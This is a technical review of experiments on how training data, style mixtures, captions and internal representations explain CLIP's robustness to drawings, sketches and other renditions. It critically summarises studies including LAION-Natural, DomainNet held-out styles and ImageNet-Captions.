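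To build the domain classifiers, one annotator sorted 19,000 random pictures from LAION-200M into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these labels, all starting from a large CLIP model. They kept the best one for finding photographs, which sorts pictures into the three groups, and the best one for finding renditions, which separates them from everything else.

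The team wanted clean collections, so they set both classifiers to a precision of 98% on a validation set, meaning that 98% of the pictures each one selected were correct. At that setting, recall, the share of all the correct pictures that a classifier finds, was only 41% for photographs and 35% for renditions. The shares of renditions found at this strict setting are therefore minimum figures. At the default setting, the classifiers select more pictures and make more mistakes.

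| Collection | Images | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.90% | 13.86% |
| ImageNet training set | 1.28 million | 0.40% | 1.18% |
| LAION-200M pruned against six test sets | 187.5 million | 6.40% | 11.83% |

Even the default figure is probably too low for LAION. Of the 19,000 pictures sorted by hand, 4,978 (26%) were renditions. The classifiers' estimate is lower partly because the team counted a picture as ambiguous whenever the two classifiers disagreed. LAION contains tens of millions of renditions, or at least 16 million, while ImageNet contains perhaps 5,000 to 15,000.

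The last row shows why the first experiment did not measure what a model can learn from photographs alone. At least 6.4% of the pruned collection consisted of renditions. The paper's text gives this as around 11 million pictures, but 6.4% of 187.5 million is 12.0 million. The same strict setting found 15.7 million before pruning, so about three quarters of the clear renditions remained in the training data of the CLIP model that scored 44% on sketches.

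### Training without renditions

The strict classifiers produced two new collections, LAION-Natural with about 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million renditions. The team filtered the test sets in the same way, because these also mixed photographs with renditions. Some pictures in ImageNet-R are close to ordinary photographs, and recognising them would raise the score of a model trained only on photographs.

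They then trained ViT-B/32 models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other collections of the same size. In two of these, called LAION-Mix, renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the photographs. Another was a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned test sets. The figure for photographs covers five sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The figure for renditions covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five parts of DomainNet, which shows 345 classes of object in six styles.

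| Training collection, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Mix with 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Mix with 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained only on photographs reached 17.81% accuracy on renditions, compared with 39.58% for the model trained on the random sample, a ratio of 0.45. It was slightly more accurate on photographs. On the uncleaned test sets the gap was smaller (21.98% against 40.66%, a ratio of 0.54), as one would expect if those sets contain some photographs.

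This is close to what the training-data account predicts, and the comparison of effective robustness fits it too. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the models trained on LAION-Natural came much closer to the line of ImageNet-trained networks than the other CLIP models did, but on the photographs in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, they were as robust as CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data. Renditions in the training data therefore explain much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but almost none of its advantage on difficult photographs.

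The few renditions in ImageNet, by contrast, seem to make no difference. The team trained some ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet pictures that their classifier had accepted as natural, and others on the same number of pictures from the unfiltered training set. The results were about the same on every kind of test. The low scores of ImageNet networks on drawings therefore fairly reflect what such networks learn from photographs.

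These models would also be a good test of OpenAI's proposal about concept neurons. If a CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural had as many of these neurons as one trained on LAION-Mix, the neurons would be unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. If the LAION-Natural model had very few, the neurons probably form because of renditions in the training data.

### Mixing photographs and renditions

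In the LAION-Mix rows, replacing 13 million photographs, less than a quarter of the collection, with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. Replacing 16 million instead raised accuracy on renditions by only another 1.3 points.

In a second series of experiments, the team started with a fixed number of photographs and added renditions step by step. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. Models evidently learn features from photographs that are also useful for drawings, but they need to train on some drawings before they can use those features well. This agrees with the results of Singer and colleagues, who improved VGG-16's performance on drawings by retraining its later layers on sketches. Adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy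 on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

The paper gives two different ranges for the best ratio of renditions to photographs. The main text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, and no table gives the scores behind the figure. The published accuracies don't settle which range is right. At 57 million images, the two LAION-Mix collections have ratios of about 1:3.4 and 1:2.6, and the second does better overall, which is consistent with a best ratio anywhere above 1:2.6. With only 16 million renditions available, the team could build an equal mixture of at most 32 million images and a 3:1 mixture of at most 21 million. For now, 1:1 is the only ratio that falls in both ranges, and it is supported only for collections much smaller than those used for the best CLIP models.

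### Statues, toys and the texture rule

The result depends on what the annotator counted as a rendition. Under the team's rule, pictures that preserve fine surface detail, including high-quality computer renderings, generally counted as natural, and pictures with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. This works well for pencil drawings and clip art, but a photograph of a bronze horse also has plenty of fine texture, so the rule could count it as natural.

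The labelling handbook only partly covers such cases. It classes a sculpture surrounded by real objects as ambiguous, and does the same for tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back, but it has no rule for toys or for a statue standing alone. Both would seem to be natural under the general rule, and the team's examples of pictures that the annotator labelled natural but the classifier labelled ambiguous include a sculpture and a large wooden ant. Yet in a sample of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R, the annotator labelled only 22 as natural, 119 as ambiguous and 859 as renditions. Some solid objects in that sample may well have been labelled renditions, possibly because a rough classifier that had learned to treat all of ImageNet-R as renditions suggested a label for each picture before the annotator checked it.

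LAION-Natural may therefore contain many photographs of statues and toys, but the number can't be determined from the published counts. The cleaning also cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847, and probably removed a good share of the pictures of solid objects. The drop from 39.58% to 17.81% is strong evidence about drawings, paintings and other flat renditions, but very little evidence about whether CLIP needs photographs of marble lions in its training data to recognise a marble lion.

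### How far the result carries

The strict setting left 63.7% of LAION-200M in neither collection. The random sample contains such pictures and LAION-Natural does not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of clear renditions with that of borderline ones, such as a photograph of a child holding a drawing. The LAION-Mix models were trained only on the two clean collections and still reached 40.78% and 42.07%, so clear renditions are enough to produce the effect. The team left open whether borderline pictures alone would be enough, though they expect pictures that combine both styles to help considerably.

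The team also did not balance the objects in the two collections. LAION-Natural may have few images of things that appear on the web mostly in drawings, such as the triceratops, and a model can't recognise a drawn triceratops if it has hardly seen the animal in any form during training. Some of the loss on renditions could therefore come from missing objects rather than missing styles. This probably doesn't explain most of the loss, because accuracy on photographs of a wide range of classes did not fall.

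Errors by the domain classifier have the opposite effect. Even at a precision of 98%, a collection of 57 million pictures would include more than a million that don't belong. Many of these are probably ambiguous images rather than clear drawings, but in the mixing experiments even a small number of renditions improved the score a lot. A model trained only on photographs might therefore score below 17.81%.

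It is harder to judge whether the finding holds for larger models and datasets. The CLIP models in the study are all ViT-B/32s trained on 4 to 57 million images, while the OpenAI model that scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R was larger and trained on about 400 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their finding should carry over because, on most of the cleaned rendition sets, models trained without renditions stayed at around 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary LAION data, whatever the size of the training set. They also cite Alex Fang and colleagues, who traced CLIP's robustness to its training data and found that architecture had little influence. If the factor of 0.4 applied to OpenAI's model, a version trained without renditions would score about 36% on ImageNet-R, almost the same as the ResNet-101's 37.7%.

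But the factor can't stay constant indefinitely. A model that already classifies nine in ten renditions correctly has much less room to improve than one at 36%, so with enough photographs the second could begin to catch up. Experiments with up to 57 million images show no sign of this, but they don't rule it out for collections ten or a hundred times larger.

### Later tests of the idea

Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an already trained CLIP model forget certain styles. They attached a small classifier to the image encoder, trained it to distinguish DomainNet pictures from random noise, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable to the classifier. At the same time, they continued training the model on 595,000 captioned pictures to preserve its general ability. As a control,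 they trained another copy on the captioned pictures alone.

Compared with the control, the forgetful model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 67.0% to 53.0% on its clip art. It also fell from 80.7% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs, which the procedure had targeted as well. On ImageNet-Sketch it fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%, a smaller drop than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A model that had forgotten what sketches look like should have done much worse on sketches from any source. The procedure seems to have damaged the model's recognition of DomainNet's own pictures more than its knowledge of a style. This makes the procedure a poor substitute for retraining, and its results weak support for the training-data account.

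In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) question how much of this robustness is explained by similar pictures in the training data. They studied CLIP models fine-tuned on labelled pictures in several styles and tested on a style left out of the fine-tuning. The similarity between a test picture and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would classify the picture correctly. Alignment, the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and that of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", measured before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy rose from almost zero at low alignment to nearly perfect at high alignment.

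Teterwak and colleagues take this to mean that a model must have learned the relevant pictures well, and that having them in the training data is not enough. That is plausible, since a model learns little about dogs from a drawing of one captioned "birthday card". But part of the correlation is nearly automatic. Zero-shot CLIP classifies by this same similarity, so it was already likely to classify a picture correctly if the picture lay near the right phrase. The team also makes no assumption about how the alignment arose. It could have come from captioned drawings in LAION, in which case their result would show how domain contamination takes effect and would not be evidence against it.

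Similar doubts apply to other tests from the ImageNet years. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that web collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so high scores on the usual tests of image distortion may reflect familiarity. It introduces six distortions meant to be new even to models trained on the web, and these proved hard for current models. This approach doesn't quite work for sketches, because they are already common on the web, but researchers can control the training data instead. Mayilvahanan's team removed renditions altogether, while *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) leaves out a single style or includes it for only some of the objects.

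## Recognising sketches of objects never seen as sketches

Suppose a model trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats. Recognising a sketched dog would then be compositional generalisation, because the model has seen dogs and sketches but never a sketch of a dog. Domain generalisation would mean recognising the sketched dog after training on no sketches, though perhaps on paintings or cartoons.

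The LAION-Natural experiment showed that CLIP needs renditions in its training data. Because the experiment removed nearly all of them at once, it could not show whether CLIP needs drawings of every object or whether drawings of some objects help it recognise drawings of others. Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles.

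### Six styles and fifteen objects

The team used DomainNet, whose 345 classes appear as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw". DomainNet has no captions, so the team generated some from templates. About half the captions named the style, as in "a sketch of a lion", and the rest used a neutral word such as "image". The team added these pictures to ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with their original titles, tags and descriptions.

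They set aside 15 classes, among them banana, lion, penguin, saxophone and traffic light. In the sketch experiment, every model classified the same sketches of these 15 objects and chose from all 345 class names, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time. All training mixtures were of similar size and included photographs of all the classes. They differed in whether they also included other styles, and whether they included the remaining 330 classes in the test style.

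The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Each column is a separate experiment with its own test style.

| Training pictures | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
| Photographs, plus 330 classes in the test style | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
| Photographs and all styles except the test style | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
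| The same, plus 330 classes in the test style | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| The same, plus all 345 classes in the test style | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although none of the added pictures was a sketch. Of the styles added one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognising clip art. Variety seems to help most when one of the training styles resembles the test style. Adding other styles did not improve accuracy on paintings, perhaps because many of DomainNet's paintings are about as detailed as photographs.

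Thousands of sketches of the 330 other objects brought no measurable benefit, which is surprising. Kempf and colleagues go further and conclude that compositional generalisation can be weaker than domain generalisation, but this is less certain. For sketches, it rests on a two-point difference between models whose results varied by about one point from run to run. For clip art and paintings, compositional generalisation is slightly stronger when the other styles are present.

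### How sketches of other objects can mislead

The team suspected that if every sketch in training shows one of 330 objects, a model can learn the shortcut that sketches always belong to those classes. This would put the 15 test objects at a disadvantage.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a part *u* for the object and a part *s* for the style, and let *w* stand for the weights that come from a class name. The difference between two scores is then

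score(cat) − score(dog) = (*w*_cat − *w*_dog) · *u* + (*w*_cat − *w*_dog) · *s*

Suppose the object term for a photographed dog is −2 and the style term is 0, so "dog" wins by 2. If the training data contained sketches of cats but none of dogs, sketch style is itself evidence for "cat", say with a style term of +3. A sketched dog then scores −2 + 3 = 1, and the model predicts "cat" even though the object part of the embedding is correct. If the training sketches had shown only teapots, and "teapot" were not a possible answer, the style would favour neither cat nor dog.

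Kempf and colleagues replaced DomainNet's sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch pictures of classes that have no counterpart among DomainNet's 345. When the training set included all the other styles, accuracy on the 15 test objects rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. When the only other training images were photographs, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. A model can therefore learn something about sketches in general from sketches of objects unrelated to the test objects.

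This replacement changed more than the overlap between training and test classes, since ImageNet-Sketch also has different pictures and more classes. In a further experiment, the team kept the ImageNet-Sketch pictures and varied how many of the 330 competing classes also appeared as sketches. With two exceptions, accuracy rose as fewer of these classes appeared as sketches, which supports the shortcut explanation.

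The model's accuracy of 36.9% closed 70% of the gap between training on photographs only (19.5%) and training on sketches of all classes (44.3%). That share depends on the choice of upper bound. A model trained on photographs and sketches of all 345 classes, but no other styles, reached 50.3%, probably because the fixed size of the training set left room for more sketches. Against this bound, the share is 56%. When sketches of the test objects were gradually added to the training set, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number, with no sign that a few examples were enough.

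The 36.9% was also measured under favourable conditions. Someone using CLIP to sort drawings will usually supply many class names that were paired with drawings in the training data and some that were not. The shortcut then makes CLIP less likely to recognise the rarely drawn objects, and the user has no simple way to avoid this.

### Doodles and the limits of aligned embeddings

The quickdraw results are much worse. The model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of those showing the 15 held-out objects. It could evidently process doodles, and it had trained on held-out objects such as lions in five other styles, but it could not combine the two to recognise doodles of those objects.

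Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions caused the low accuracy on held-out doodles. A doodle of a lion looks so unlike a photographed lion that it may be easier for the model to place all doodles near captions containing "doodle" than to place each one near other pictures of its object. A plot of the embeddings did show the doodles in a separate region. The team then trained a new model with neutral captions only, and it placed the doodles among the other pictures. But accuracy on the held-out doodles did not improve. It was 0.7%, compared with 46.2% for the other 330 classes.

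Aligning the embeddings of whole styles is not enough for CLIP to recognise individual objects. If a doodled lion had the same embedding as a typical photographed lion, CLIP would have to give it the same answer. But the embeddings of doodles and photographs can overlap as groups even when doodled lions lie next to photographed pizzas. The plot shows that the styles overlap, while the accuracy shows that the individual objects do not match. To find out why, the team looked at the layers before the embedding.

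### Measuring what two styles share

To measure how much the embeddings themselves share features across styles, Kempf and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features. For each of the 15 classes, they listed the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most important features in two styles and calculated the percentage that appeared in both lists. Training on all styles except the test style, instead of on photographs only, raised this overlap by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art. Adding 330 classes in the test style gave slightly smaller increases, 3.4 and 6.9 points.

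The autoencoder extracted poor features from the main models, so these numbers come from models trained with CC12M, a collection of about ten million captioned web pictures, as the base. Including the 330 classes gave slightly higher accuracy (51.7% against 51.2% on sketches, 48.7% against 46.1% on clip art) but a slightly smaller increase in overlap. Diverse training was therefore associated with more shared features and higher accuracy, but among the models with diverse training, more sharing did not mean higher accuracy.

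For the intermediate layers, the team used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of the distance comparison that Singer and colleagues applied to VGG-16. Let each row of *X* be the average activations for one class in one style, and each row of *Y* the same for another style. The matrices *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ then record how similar every pair of classes is within each style. The measure is

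CKA = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √(HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*))

where HSIC is a statistic that is large when the two matrices, after centring, have high and low entries in the same places. CKA is 1 if both styles arrange the classes in the same pattern and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Quickdraw had the lowest values of the six styles, and its gap to the others was wider for the held-out classes. Like the correlation of distances, CKA does not show whether a doodled lion lies near a photographed one.

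The third analysis concerned circuits, the connected units that carry out one computation. The team identified a circuit for each class in each style. They began with the indirect effect of each neuron on the score for the class:

indirect effect = score with the neuron set to zero − score without the change

A large negative value means the neuron normally raises the score. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so the team estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in a neuron's activation. They kept the 10% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. To form the circuit, they connected each of these neurons to the three neurons in earlier layers that influenced it most.

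Two circuits can be compared by the proportion of neurons they share. If each has 100 neurons in a layer and 40 are the same, they share 40 out of 160 different neurons, or 25%. To include the connections, the team used a measure from graph theory. They gave every neuron a new label made from its own label and those of its neighbours, repeated this three times, and counted how many labels the two circuits had in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to the circuits for the same classes in other styles. The average for the remaining styles was 0.268.

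| | Clip art | Sketch | Photograph | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit similarity, all classes | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.218 |
| Circuit similarity, held-out classes | 0.278 | 0.275 | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.258 | 0.211 |

Infographics come second to last, and the model also recognised few held-out objects in that style (12.7% with diverse training). This fits the idea that a model needs shared circuits to recombine objects and styles, but the differences are small and there are only six styles. Kempf and colleagues add that circuits are slightly less similar for held-out classes, but their figures show this only for quickdraw, clip art and photographs, and show the opposite for the other three styles.

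### Do shared circuits cause the generalisation?

Kempf and colleagues write in the published abstract that successful generalisation "requires" sufficiently shared representations and circuits. Their experiments give causal evidence about training data, because they changed the mixture and observed the effect on accuracy. For circuits, they use indirect effects. An indirect effect estimates how a score changes when one neuron is switched off, so it supports a causal claim about that neuron and that score. But the claim that a model fails on doodles because its circuits overlap too little is based on a correlation across styles.

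The correlation between different circuits and wrong answers has at least two other possible explanations. Doodles lack the shading, detail and proportions of other pictures, which could separately cause both. The wrong answers could also cause part of the difference in circuits. When a model gives a doodled lion a low score for "lion", the neurons that most affect that score need not be the ones that would produce a high score, so the circuit may overlap less with the one for photographed lions.

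A direct test would change how much circuitry is shared without changing the training pictures. One could add a training term that rewards similar activations for doodles and clip art of the same object, using only the 330 classes, and check whether accuracy on the other 15 rises. In a trained model, one could switch off neurons shared by sketches and photographs and measure how much performance drops on held-out sketches, using the same kind of control as in the test for concept neurons. Without such a test, shared circuits are a plausible description of how a model that generalises works, and their absence is a useful warning sign, but it isn't established that they cause the generalisation.

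### When objects and styles add up

Separate theoretical work asks what embeddings must look like for recombination to succeed. The simplest answer is the sum used above, in which an object part and a style part add up to the whole:

*z*(object, style) = *u*(object) + *s*(style)

If this holds exactly, three known embeddings determine the missing fourth:

*z*(dog, sketch) = *z*(dog, photograph) + *z*(cat, sketch) − *z*(cat, photograph)

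For example, if the photographed dog is at (4, 1), the photographed cat at (1, 1) and the sketched cat at (1, 3), the sketched dog must be at (4, 3). A readout that uses only the first number would separate dogs from cats in either style, even though the embedding as a whole is not form-independent, since its second number varies with the style.

Two attributes with *n* values each have *n*² combinations but only 2*n* parts to learn, one for each value. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if each embedding is exactly the sum of its two parts, and the parts are sufficiently independent of one another, a linear classifier trained on two combinations for each value can get every other combination right.

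Networks do not acquire this structure easily. The team trained ResNet-50s on simple images in which they controlled pairs of attributes, such as the colour and identity of a digit. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new combinations, their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%, even though the team had chosen the version of each network with the best test score. In a harder setting, where each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% with four times as many training images.

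More combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues measured how well the sum describes the embeddings with

*R*² = 1 − Σ|*z* − (*u* + *s*)|² / Σ|*z* − *z̄*|²

where *z̄* is the average embedding, *u* and *s* stand for the parts of the two attributes, and 1 means a perfect fit. With less than about a tenth of all combinations in training, the networks failed to learn even the separate attributes reliably. With a quarter, a classifier trained on every combination could read the attributes from the embeddings, but the sum was still a poor description. Only above about three quarters did *R*² exceed 0.8, and accuracy on new combinations then passed 90% on most of the datasets.

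By this standard, the training in Kempf's experiment was extremely diverse. With all styles and 330 sketched classes, it covered 2,055 of the 2,070 possible pairs of class and style, over 99%. Yet accuracy on the held-out sketches was 16 points below the upper bound, and accuracy on the held-out doodles was almost zero. High coverage is evidently not enough when one attribute is a drawing style. Six styles may be too few to learn from. Changing a photograph to a doodle also alters nearly everything in the picture, whereas changing a digit's colour leaves its outline intact.

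A later paper turns the question around and asks which structure a model must have if it recombines attributes successfully. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, impose demanding conditions. A linear readout trained on any permitted selection of combinations must classify all the others correctly, and its predicted probabilities must not depend on which selection it was. For attributes with two values each, they prove that the embeddings must then be sums of parts, and that the directions in which different attributes vary must be at right angles. For dogs, cats, photographs and sketches this means

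(*u*(dog) − *u*(cat)) · (*s*(sketch) − *s*(photograph)) = 0

The condition rules out the shortcut described earlier. If the step from photograph to sketch is at right angles to the step from cat to dog, changing a photograph to a sketch doesn't shift a readout along the cat-to-dog direction towards either animal.

Large pretrained models satisfy these conditions only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, its relative SigLIP and the DINO models, which train on pictures without text. *R*² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The average similarity between directions for different attributes was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network (0 means right angles). Models with a higher *R*² were also more accurate on new combinations, but this is again a correlation. The test images differed in attributes such as shape, position, colour and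 background, but not in whether they were photographs or sketches. The proof also assumes a finished encoder with readouts trained on different selections, whereas a real CLIP encoder comes from one training run on one collection.

The same measurement would be useful on DomainNet. If the sum describes sketches well and doodles badly there, it would explain both of Kempf's results without reference to circuits.

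A network's design may also make recombination easier. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and report that networks designed to keep attributes from interfering with each other improved accuracy by 23.43%. These networks needed 16% more parameters than ordinary ones, compared with 600% more when each attribute had a fully separate network. CLIP has no such design, so any ability to recombine objects and styles must come from its training.

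### From small models to web-scale CLIP

Kempf and colleagues trained their models on about half a million to ten million pictures, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP. Their main pattern held with other image encoders and a different version of the training goal, though a small vision transformer recognised only 6 to 8% of the held-out sketches under any mixture. Adding styles helped less when the base collection was larger. With CC12M, the model classified 48.3% of the sketches correctly without any added styles, and the other styles raised this by only three points. CC12M itself contains many sketches and clip-art images, possibly including the 15 test objects, so this is no longer a strict test of recombination. The shortcut still persisted with CC12M, where adding sketches of the 330 competing classes without the other styles lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%.

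One comparison suggests that the small models give a fair estimate of the effect of removing renditions from the training data. Kempf's model trained only on photographs was 44% as accurate as the model trained on everything. For LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures and different test sets, the corresponding figure was 45%.

Doodles remain difficult for large models as well. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that pretrained CLIP has low zero-shot accuracy on quickdraw pictures. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers trained on 20 photographs per class and on images from a generator given prompts such as "a sketch image of a" followed by the class name. The generated images considerably improved accuracy on clip art, paintings and sketches but helped little with quickdraw, probably because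 the generator could not produce anything as crude as a doodle.

Kempf and colleagues also apply their result to the pruning experiment by Mayilvahanan's team, in which CLIP lost only 5.4 points on sketches. They liken the deleted pictures to the missing sketches of the 15 objects and say that compositional generalisation could be the main reason for the small loss, though other factors still need to be ruled out.

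The comparison is only loose, because the pruning removed images by similarity rather than by class, so drawings of the test objects could remain in the collection. The pruned model kept 89% of its accuracy on sketches. Kempf's models, trained without any sketches of the test objects, reached 63% of the upper bound when the training sketches showed competing classes and 83% when they did not. The pruned model may have done better because its training set was much larger, but remaining sketches of the test objects probably helped too. A cleaner experiment would delete every rendition of certain classes from LAION, keep their photographs, and leave all other classes untouched.

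Research on sketch-based image retrieval, which uses a sketch to find matching photographs, fits the idea that training on a variety of drawn objects helps. *SeCo-SBIR* (2026) adapts a pretrained CLIP model to this task and tests it on classes absent from the sketches used for adaptation. Retrieval improved as the number of sketched classes used for adaptation grew from 20 to 104. However, CLIP's original training data probably already included drawings of the test classes.

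The best evidence that web-scale CLIP recombines what it has learned comes from tests on new combinations of objects. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, searched the training data of several CLIP models, up to LAION-400M, for 945 kinds of object. They then selected test pictures whose objects had each appeared in training, but never all together. When finding the right picture for a caption, the models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When finding the right caption for a picture, they did slightly worse on the new combinations.

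Success also depended on how often each object had appeared. The team summarised a picture's objects by the geometric mean of their frequencies, so a picture with one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times gets √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Retrieval succeeded more often when this number was higher, for both new and familiar combinations. A rare object therefore limits performance even when its companion is common. A set of three or more objects counted as new even if the model had trained on every pair in it, so some of these tests are easier than they sound.

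Wiedemer and colleagues could not measure style in the same way, because their object-detection tools do not reliably detect style. They expect the result to extend to single objects with unusual attributes or textures. If it also extends to drawings, CLIP should recognise a sketch of an object that people often photograph but rarely draw, since both the object and the style are common on the web, but it should have trouble with rare objects and rare styles. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kempf's model failed on doodles despite having trained on plenty of doodles and plenty of pictures of lions.

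## What captions and the training objective add

The captions, as well as the choice of pictures, could explain part of CLIP's robustness. If a photograph, a cartoon and a bronze statue are all captioned "dog", training moves their embeddings towards that of the word, even though the pictures look very different.

### How one word can connect two pictures

CLIP trains by minimising a contrastive loss, which is small when each picture fits its own text better than the other texts in the sample. Let *p*(*i* | *i*) be the probability of the right text given picture *i*, calculated from the cosine similarities as before, and *q*(*i* | *i*) the probability of the right picture given text *i*. For *n* pairs,

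loss = −(1/2*n*) Σᵢ [ln *p*(*i* | *i*) + ln *q*(*i* | *i*)]

Suppose a photograph and a drawing of a dog appear in different samples, each with the text "dog". At first, the photograph's embedding lies 60° to one side of the word's embedding, and the drawing's lies 60° to the other. Each picture has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the word, but their similarity to each other is cos 120° = −0.5. Training then moves both pictures to within 20° of the word, which raises their similarity to it to at least about 0.94. The pictures are now at most 40° apart, so their similarity to each other is at least about 0.77, although the loss never compared them directly.

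Real captions for a photo and a drawing of a dog usually differ. If they are "my dog on the beach" and "pencil drawing of a dog", the loss also rewards features that tell the two pictures apart, including stylistic ones.

Class labels can link photographs and drawings just as a shared word in captions can. An ordinary classifier minimises −ln of the probability of the right class, and its weights *w*_dog serve the same purpose as the word's embedding. If photographs and drawings are both labelled "dog", training pulls both towards *w*_dog. Captions can have an advantage over labels only if something else matters, such as the details they mention or the way the loss compares them within a batch.

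### Captions and labels on the same photographs

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares captions with labels on the same pictures, using the original text recovered for part of ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, and an early release of the collection lists their web addresses. The team found 642,147 Flickr images from the ImageNet benchmark's classes and obtained each one's title, description and tags. They removed pictures outside the standard training set and texts with profanity, which left 463,622 captioned images that they called ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the class name for 94% of these images.

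The team trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the labels. They also trained classifiers on smaller subsets of the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100 | 31.5 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Labels | 30 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
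| Labels | 40 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text encoder | 100 | 38.3 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| Labels | 60 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 7.2 |
| Labels written as phrases, contrastive loss | 100 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| Labels | 100 | 48.7 | 21.6 | 10.8 |

With all the images, the label-trained classifier was twice as accurate as the caption-trained model on ImageNet-R, but it was also much more accurate on photographs. Interpolating between the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images gives a fairer comparison, at the caption-trained model's ImageNet accuracy of 31.5%. A label-trained classifier with that accuracy would score about 12% on ImageNet-R and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch, slightly more than the caption-trained model. Captions therefore did not improve effective robustness.

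A better text encoder did not change this. The team used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captioned pictures. They kept its weights fixed and trained a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy rose on every test, but only about as much as expected from the higher ImageNet score.

The contrastive loss did not help on renditions either. When the team replaced the captions with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", the model beat the classifier on ImageNet but did worse on both rendition sets. The two models also differed in optimiser and number of passes through the data, so the loss may not have caused the lower scores.

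These experiments are a weak test of whether a shared word in the captions connects photographs with drawings, because ImageNet-Captions contains hardly any drawings. If renditions are as rare there as in ImageNet as a whole, there are perhaps 2,000 to 5,500 of them, spread over 999 classes.

### Web pictures with most of their text removed

Fang and colleagues used a more varied collection, YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on all the images and their text reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets.

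The alternative model was first trained with SimCLR, which uses only images. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give them similar embeddings and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The team then searched the pictures' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network to predict those classes. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets. Both models therefore kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

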